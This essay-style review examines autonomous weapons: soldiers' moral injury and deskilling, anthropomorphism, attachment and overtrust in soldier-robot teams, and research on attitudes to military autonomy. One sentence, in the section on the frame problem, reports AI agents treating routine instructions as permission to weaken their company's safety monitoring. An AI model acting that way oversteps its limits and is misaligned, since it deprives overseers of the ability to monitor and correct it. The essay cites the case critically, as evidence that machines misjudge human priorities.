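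Other studies found less psychological harm. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,094 US Air Force drone crew members for a 2014 article, and only 1.6 per cent reported high levels of PTSD symptoms. The crews' main complaints were understaffing, extra duties and shift work. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. After adjusting for age, experience and earlier mental health problems, they found similar rates of mental health diagnoses and counselling in the two groups.

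None of these figures measures moral injury, and they suggest only that taking pilots out of danger brings little psychological benefit. A drone pilot still aims and fires, and may watch a target for days beforehand and see the bodies afterwards. An AWS could remove the decision and the watching as well as the danger. If deciding and watching cause the harm, AWS might protect soldiers where drones don't. To find out, researchers would have to give the same moral injury questionnaire to soldiers who choose targets and to soldiers who launch weapons that choose their own.

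The second group may not escape. In *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), Alexander examines teams that combine a machine's precision with a human's grasp of the situation, and argues that people in them can become "enmeshed" with the machines. This creates new kinds of moral exposure. A lieutenant who sends an AWS into a village and learns that it has killed a family may feel that she killed them, even though she did not pick them out and could not have stopped the attack. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people judge themselves or others by results that were partly beyond their control.

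The argument for regulating AWS further weakens the argument that they protect soldiers from moral injury. If programmers, trainers and commanders remain accountable for an AWS, as *Taming the Killer Robot* argues, then they can still feel guilty when it kills, and the machine spreads the burden of killing rather than removing it. Spreading it might still help, since a programmer who wrote part of the code two years ago will probably feel less guilt than a soldier who pulled the trigger. But that protection will shrink as an army convinces its people that they are accountable for what the weapon does.

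The case for AWS also depends on whether they are better than the alternatives. Ned Dobos, another philosopher at UNSW Canberra, has discussed drugs as a means of prevention. A pill that blunts emotional memory could be cheaper than a fleet of robots, but on the character view it is a poor remedy, because the soldier still kills and loses the feeling that would help him recognize when a killing was wrong.

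Preparation looks more promising. In *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury*, Wing Commander Woolley (2025) asks whether armed forces do enough to prepare remote crews to kill and to live with it. Leadership may matter too. In another study listed by ARQ, of 551 military personnel with combat deployments, Cornwell and colleagues found that those with more ethical leaders tended to cope in healthier ways. This is a correlation, and people who cope well may simply think better of their leaders. Still, armies can improve training and leadership without taking any decision away from soldiers. A MinAI-type weapon could also help, because a missile that turns away from a hospital keeps the soldier who fired it from destroying one.

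### What soldiers would lose

If autonomous weapons killed more civilians than human soldiers do, no army could justify using them on the grounds that they protect its soldiers' peace of mind. The harder question is whether anything would still be wrong with handing over the killing to machines that are at least as careful as people.

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argues that soldiers' virtues would erode if machines took over decisions about using force. She follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practice. An honest person has learnt whom to tell the truth, when and how, and good intentions can't replace that learning. Courage, compassion and restraint in war likewise depend on repeated decisions about using force. Soldiers who no longer make those decisions will lose the skills they need to act well, however sincerely they want to. Skill is necessary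 for virtue but not sufficient, since someone can judge well and then not act on the judgement, or act well only to impress others.

Vallor thinks more than the individual soldier is at stake. Military virtue distinguishes soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, gives enemies some reason to show each other restraint, and allows a society to welcome its soldiers home.

She takes the idea of deskilling from the study of factories, where automated machine tools devalued the skills of machinists. She admits that computers have often had the opposite effect, freeing office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Whether a particular technology deskills people is therefore, in her words, "an empirical question". For AWS, her case rests on analogy and a theory of how people learn virtue, with much less data behind it than the case about moral injury.

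According to Vallor, the danger remains even when a human is on the loop. This is plausible, because someone who watches a screen and intervenes twice a year gets very little practice in moral judgement. Soldiers in the field would get even less under the indirect, asynchronous control that Galliott and his co-authors accept. That control would require moral judgement from planners and programmers, who might gain the skills that soldiers lose. But many of them would be civilians, and they would not be present when a prisoner needed protection or an order needed refusing.

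Later writers have made stronger claims. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls moral deskilling "a tangible threat" because he thinks autonomous weapons will make military personnel slack. He worries less about a single war crime than about virtues that keep their names but lose most of their substance. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, draw on the history of systematic killing to argue that autonomous violence erodes the moral agency of those who kill and encourages them to devalue their targets. They argue that people have also committed atrocities dispassionately, contrary to the common claim that a machine without anger or fear will fight more humanely. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* accepts that the question is important but disputes whether "deskilling" is the right concept, partly because the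 debate confuses the soldier with the warrior.

The deskilling argument is strongest for decisions about people. Automating a naval gun that shoots down missiles takes away hardly any moral practice, but it prevents no moral injury either, because nobody suffers moral injury from shooting down a missile. Deciding whether a man at a checkpoint is reaching for a phone or a detonator exercises a soldier's judgement and can also haunt him for life. An army therefore can't escape the trade-off between preserving moral skill and preventing moral injury by automating only tasks like missile defence. If it also automated decisions about people, it could try to replace the lost practice with simulators, as airlines do for pilots who mostly fly on autopilot. But soldiers would get little practice in bearing responsibility for their judgements, because simulated civilians don't die.

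### Can virtue survive without danger?

Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, think that critics exaggerate the damage to soldiers' character. They reply mainly to arguments about risk. Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that a drone pilot thousands of kilometres from the enemy has nothing to fear and so doesn't need courage. On this view, the pilot also cannot show loyalty, because he or she risks nothing for comrades. Mercy is difficult too, because a team often makes the decision to kill and the target appears only as a shape on a screen. Other philosophers conclude that soldiers who fight in safety should rely mainly on rules.

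Rebera and Wood accept that the virtues will change somewhat, but point out that they have survived such changes before. In 1139 a Church council condemned the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers, yet soldiers went on being brave and merciful with crossbows, and later with rifles and artillery. They also argue that rules don't remove the need for good judgement, because someone has to interpret them and recognise the exceptions. Both points are convincing, and the second is also an argument against replacing a soldier's judgement with a list of instructions.

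Their main modern example is drone pilots in Ukraine, whose conduct they think clearly shows that martial virtues still matter. But they acknowledge that many of these pilots work so close to the front that they are in almost constant danger of being killed, so the example provides little evidence about virtue without risk. It provides even less about deskilling, because Vallor worries about soldiers who no longer make the decisions, and these pilots make them every day.

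In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its crew decided to spare him and guided him to their lines. They would not have had this opportunity to show mercy if they had launched an autonomous weapon and left it to operate unsupervised.

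## Soldiers and robots in one team: trust, attachment and adoption

A soldier who works with autonomous machines has to predict what they will do, decide when to rely on them and sometimes leave one behind. In *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) examine these problems in hybrid teams of soldiers and machines. They thought armies would need such teams because machines at that stage could "only complement human work in military context, not replace it".

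### The frame problem, then and now

Their reason was the frame problem. Suppose a robot is carrying ammunition through a village where washing usually hangs in the yards. Today the yards are empty, and a soldier who notices this suspects an ambush. The robot's cameras record the same yards, but nothing in its software marks missing laundry as important. Engineers could add laundry to a list of warning signs, but the list would never be complete. Checking every recorded fact would take too long, and to choose which facts to ignore, the robot would already need to know which ones matter.

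The article opens with AI's victories over human F-16 pilots in DARPA's simulated dogfights. These victories are consistent with the frame problem, because a simulator's programmers decide in advance which facts exist in it. Cappuccio and colleagues say machines can operate fully autonomously only in tightly controlled settings, which armies almost never find on a battlefield.

The claim is now five years old, and AI agents have made part of it out of date. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers, but an agent that works for this long still has to pick out the few relevant files and error messages from a great many others. The frame problem was supposed to prevent much of this.

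The 2021 article also said that machines could not reliably interpret human priorities, and that still looks right. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Unlike weakened monitoring, which a company can restore, a shot fired on patrol can't be undone. The useful question for an army is now how often a machine misjudges human priorities and how much harm each mistake does.

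Driving resembles war more than programming does, because a car must judge an open-ended scene within seconds. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) reviews ten areas, from sensors to public policy, in which self-driving vehicles still struggled. On the industry's scale of automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5, a level 4 car drives itself in suitable settings. Engineers might build one from several narrow AIs that each handle a task such as parking or overtaking. A level 5 car would drive anywhere, and Dong and colleagues think it would need a general grasp of what is going on, including the ability to tell a traffic queue from a procession. Both are lines of slow vehicles, and the right response depends on why they are slow.

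Dong and colleagues reported that no privately owned vehicle had approval to drive itself at level 4 or 5. They also had doubts about robotaxis, which needed human supervision and could not use highways. The point about highways became outdated between the review's online release in 2023 and its journal publication in 2026, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three American metropolitan areas in November 2025. Still, success on roads is weaker evidence about battlefields than it may seem, because other drivers want to avoid a crash, while an enemy will study a machine's habits to trap it.

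### Reading a machine's goals

However capable a machine is, the soldiers beside it need to know what it is about to do. Cappuccio and colleagues think soldiers will predict this mainly through anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits, such as goals and feelings, in machines. Drivers already do something similar when they see a car drift towards the edge of its lane. They see an impatient driver and expect the car to overtake, without working this out from rules.

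The article applies this to a military convoy that includes driverless trucks. Drivers behind a driverless truck can anticipate its movements if it moves like one with a person at the wheel, but they may react late if engineers have removed the small cues that suggest intention. The authors admit that direct evidence on this is sparse, and they rely on common sense and the know-how of car designers.

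Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and implicit anthropomorphism. Explicit anthropomorphism is what soldiers would say about a robot if asked. Implicit anthropomorphism shows in how they react to it before they have time to think. A soldier can be certain that a robot feels nothing and still wince when a bullet hits it. Cappuccio and his co-authors match this distinction to two families of theory about how people understand each other. Cognitivist theories hold that people infer each other's beliefs and desires. Embodied theories, Cappuccio's own field, hold that people grasp each other's aims directly, through their bodies and through practice in dealing with others, which is the only kind of understanding fast enough for a firefight.

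Cappuccio and colleagues therefore see anthropomorphism as part of the ability that lets people coordinate at all, not as a mistake for training to correct. In their view, an army that managed to suppress it would make its teams slower. They expect anthropomorphism to matter most in "hot" scenarios such as combat, where people act on what they perceive, and little in "cold" ones such as analysing intelligence at a desk.

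They name several benefits. A soldier who can direct a robot with a gesture or a glance needs less training and has more attention free for other tasks. The Australian forces tested software in which virtual human characters gave units information during complex operations, although plain text and graphs would have been easier to build. But an enemy can exploit the same tendency. They suggest that when a pilot fights a drone, the outcome may depend on how well the pilot reads its behaviour, and that designers may want to conceal or misrepresent the drone's aims.

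In *Saving Private Robot* (2022, online 2021), Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval extend the argument to communication with allies, civilians and adversaries. They recommend changing how machines are designed and how troops are trained to account for anthropomorphism. This works better for soldiers than for civilians, who get no training. A villager who mistakes a robot's pause for permission to walk past it could be killed.

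### Attachment and its price

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their bomb-disposal robots names and genders and grieved when they lost one. One unit asked the workshop to repair its damaged robot without replacing the parts, so that it would get the same robot back. At least one soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire.

Julie Carpenter, who studied these teams, worried that a more human or animal-like design would make matters worse. "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making," she said in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* (2013). Cappuccio and colleagues reply that the evidence of risky behaviour is scarce and anecdotal. They add that even if soldiers regularly became too attached, monitoring and training could "easily" counter the risk. They cite no study showing this, and "easily" is hard to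 reconcile with their view that the tendency is deep, automatic and probably innate.

Two years before the article that the US Air Force helped to fund, the University of South Australia (2019) announced an experiment that provided better evidence than anecdote. Mark Billinghurst, James Wen and others conducted it at the US Air Force Academy. Participants carried out simulated tasks with either a personified robot or one without human traits. Teams with the personified robot were 12 per cent less likely to put it in danger of destruction. They achieved about as much overall as the other teams by working harder and taking more risks themselves.

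The announcement does not give the number of participants, and people risk little in a simulation. The result partly supports both sides. Attachment did not reduce what the teams achieved, which fits the view that it need not be harmful. But an army buys a bomb-disposal robot to take the risk, and personifying it moved some of that risk back to people. The experimenters produced the effect by changing how they presented the robot, so an army could reduce it the same way, without training anyone out of a habit.

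### Trusting a robot that guesses

Misplaced trust may be more dangerous than affection. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested for such trust with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, each with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, and said which symbol it had shown and how confident they were. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this twelve times, after seeing pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

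The robot's answers were random, and it had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision about killing in 61.9 per cent of cases in the first experiment, with 135 students, and 66.7 per cent in the second, with 423 people online. Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second.

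Human likeness made little difference. In the first experiment, people deferred to a life-sized robot in the room no more often than to the same robot on a screen. In the second, they changed their identification of the target in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid, and in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that answered only in a text box. Perceived competence mattered more. Participants who thought the robot intelligent deferred to it more often, and in the second experiment participants on average rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

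Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers, and they say that the task does not resemble real targeting procedures. They deliberately made it difficult and never told participants who had been right, so nobody could learn that the robot was guessing. A trained crew that sees the results of its strikes should do better. But crews often don't learn the truth about a strike for weeks, if ever, and the experiment reproduces that lack of feedback well.

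Participants sat at a screen and could take as long as they liked over the final photograph, so this was a cold scenario. Cappuccio and colleagues would predict that human likeness has only a small effect in such a scenario, as it did here. But participants deferred in about two thirds of cases, so soldiers could still kill on bad advice even if an army managed anthropomorphism perfectly.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. This might help, but their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, so a pause alone may achieve little. Telling crews how often the system has been wrong in similar cases seems more promising, if that error rate is known.

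### Human shapes and machine commanders

Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, object to human-shaped robots partly because soldiers could confuse them with people. A soldier who sees a distant figure that might be a robot may fire more readily and kill a person. A soldier who deliberately shot a civilian could claim to have mistaken the victim for a robot. They also warn that soldiers may become attached to such robots and hesitate to sacrifice one to save a person.

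The argument about mistaken identity is strong, and it assumes only that soldiers may see poorly and be afraid. It also leaves much of the case for anthropomorphism intact, because a truck or a drone can move in ways that reveal its next manoeuvre without having a face or legs. An army could therefore forbid humanoid bodies and still want robots whose movements soldiers can read. The drawback, which Mamak and Kowalczewska partly acknowledge, is that soldiers also become attached to robots that look nothing like people, and movement may trigger this attachment.

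Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, builds on both of Cappuccio's articles about anthropomorphism. He agrees that the evidence of risky behaviour is mostly anecdotal and does not justify prohibiting humanlike design. But he fears that soldiers who see a machine as an agent will blame it and feel less responsible, and that they may care more about their machines than about enemy soldiers. He calls much of his discussion speculative, but the worry about responsibility matters for Cappuccio and Galliott's case for regulation, which depends on people remaining accountable for what a weapon does.

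In his abstract in UNSW Canberra's *The Pacific Rim Strategic Policy Conference* (2023), Robert Sparrow disputes Paul Scharre's image of the human-machine team as a "centaur", in which a human head directs a machine body. Sparrow and Adam Henschke instead expect "minotaurs", with a machine as the head and human beings as the body. They argue that AI is improving faster at the thinking that war requires than robots are at handling objects or crossing rough ground, so officers will often be easier to replace than infantrymen.

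Sparrow sees benefits as well as dangers in AI command. He and Henschke have suggested that putting soldiers under it will often be ethically imperative, because faster decisions could prevent friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive. The progress of AI since 2023 makes their forecast more plausible, but it doesn't remove the frame problem. That problem would do more damage in a commander than in a robot that carries ammunition, because a whole platoon would act on the commander's misjudgement. Soldiers under AI command would also get less practice in moral judgement than soldiers who only supervise a weapon.

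If an officer formally commands an AI adviser but follows its advice whenever it conflicts with their own judgment, the AI is already directing the team. The experiments by Holbrook and colleagues suggest that armies could end up with such "minotaur" teams without deciding to create them or changing their doctrine.

### Trust, acceptance and tolerance

Cappuccio and colleagues borrow three terms from research on social robots to describe how soldiers regard machines. *Trust* is the expectation that a machine is intelligent and able enough to do its job. *Acceptance* concerns how likeable and credible it is as a companion or co-worker. *Tolerance* is the willingness to give it authority over, and responsibility for, decisions that only people used to make. Galliott had written about soldiers' tolerance in 2018.

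Trust, attachment and adoption do not always occur together. A sailor may trust a gun to hit incoming missiles and still refuse to let it choose human targets. A medic may enjoy working with a robot that she would never trust with a diagnosis. An army that asked its people only whether they "accept autonomy" would not distinguish between these cases.

Cappuccio, Galliott, Eyssel and Lanteri returned to the three attitudes in *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance* (2024), which proposes new tools for monitoring them. Technology resistance is reluctance to adopt a new technology, and Dong and colleagues also list it among the obstacles to self-driving vehicles. Measuring the attitudes separately is useful because their remedies differ. Better performance may win over people who doubt a machine's competence, but people who think a machine should never decide whom to kill would have no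 reason to change their minds.

Existing tools measure only part of this. Holbrook and colleagues used the Godspeed questionnaire, which asks people to rate a robot's intelligence, likeability, safety, liveliness and resemblance to a human being. The intelligence rating is close to a measure of trust and the likeability rating to one of acceptance, but none of the ratings measures tolerance. Questionnaires also record mainly explicit attitudes, whereas implicit reactions guide soldiers in combat, according to the 2021 article. Researchers have to observe behaviour to measure those reactions. The number of times participants changed a decision to kill was therefore a better measure of their trust than any rating of the robot's intelligence.

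### Attitudes in the Indo-Pacific

Attitudes may also differ between allies who have to fight together. In a 2021 article in the journal *Information*, Wyatt and Galliott used survey data to compare how policymakers and scholars in the Asia-Pacific think about the ethics of autonomous systems, including meaningful human control. They criticised treating one set of values as universal and called for more culturally inclusive value-sensitive design. This is a useful correction, although policymakers and scholars may think quite differently from the soldiers who use the machines or the civilians who live near them.

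Cappuccio then led a project called "Cultural Attitudes in the Age of Autonomy", supported by an Australian government Defence grant. Its conference took place in Canberra from 29 November to 1 December 2023. According to UNSW Canberra, the speakers were to discuss how military cultures, innovation systems, and ethnic and religious traditions might shape attitudes to autonomous technology, and so affect how well allied forces can work together.

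The conference gave critics a prominent platform. Toby Walsh, who had attacked his university's research on autonomous weapons in 2019, gave a keynote on the challenges and opportunities of such weapons. Toni Erskine gave another on the danger of misplaced responsibility when people mistake machines for moral agents. Sparrow presented his work on minotaurs. Military officers and arms companies also spoke, and Palantir gave a keynote on algorithmic warfare. The speaker list includes several people from South Korea and Japan but none from a Chinese institution or the ICRC.

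Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO gave the talk closest to Cappuccio's own interests. He described three ways to keep meaningful human control. People can steer a weapon in real time, as they do with a Reaper drone, or set its task beforehand, as with the Harpy, which can search for an enemy radar for up to two hours. If a situation is too unpredictable or the system too complex for either method, he would make the AI a teammate. He admitted that the mutual trust this requires is much harder to design and verify. This approach would also leave armies relying most on trust where a machine's behaviour is hardest to check.

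Cappuccio continued the work alone in his 2026 article *East Asian Attitudes Towards Defence Autonomous Technologies*. Any study of this subject has to separate the effects of culture from those of a country's circumstances. South Korea faces a heavily armed neighbour, and South Koreans might welcome autonomous weapons for that reason, whatever their traditions. The conference's themes included the same problem of what causal role culture plays in conflict, "if any at all". One way to separate the two would be to compare countries with similar traditions but different enemies.

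### Ethics or uptake?

Measuring attitudes can be useful for ethics. One of the eleven principles in *Taming the Killer Robot* requires that a weapon be acceptable to the society it defends, and applying that principle requires knowing what people think. Surveys can also reveal objections that engineers have missed.

But the same measurements can help an army persuade people to accept a decision it has already made. The project's conference treated culture as important because it affects whether people embrace or resist innovation, and thus how effective autonomous systems are. One of its themes was "adoption propensity". The term "technology resistance" is also biased towards adoption, since it makes refusal sound like an obstacle. Some people refuse a weapon for good reasons, and those whose tolerance is low because they have thought about Asaro's argument do not need better persuasion.

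A good test of an institution's purpose is how it reacts to an unwelcome result. If a survey finds that most people reject a weapon, an institution concerned with ethics will treat this as a reason to change or abandon the weapon, while one concerned with adoption will change its message. Most Australians opposed lethal autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll, yet Australia's policy did not move towards a ban.

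In a survey experiment that Srinjoy Bose, Keith Carter and Paul Lushenko presented at the conference, giving Americans more detail about the target could reduce their support for a drone strike. Public acceptance therefore depends partly on how much people know, and it should carry little moral weight if the army has kept the details secret.

A robot's design can also raise trust scores. The 2021 article reports that robots with humanlike behaviour seem more likeable and more intelligent, and that these impressions predict more resilient trust. If engineers design robots to behave this way, a high trust score may reflect the robot's manner more than its reliability. Researchers could guard against this by asking soldiers how often they think the machine is wrong and comparing their answers with its actual error rate. If the comparison showed that soldiers trusted the machine too much, the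 army would have a reason to lower their trust, even if that slowed adoption.
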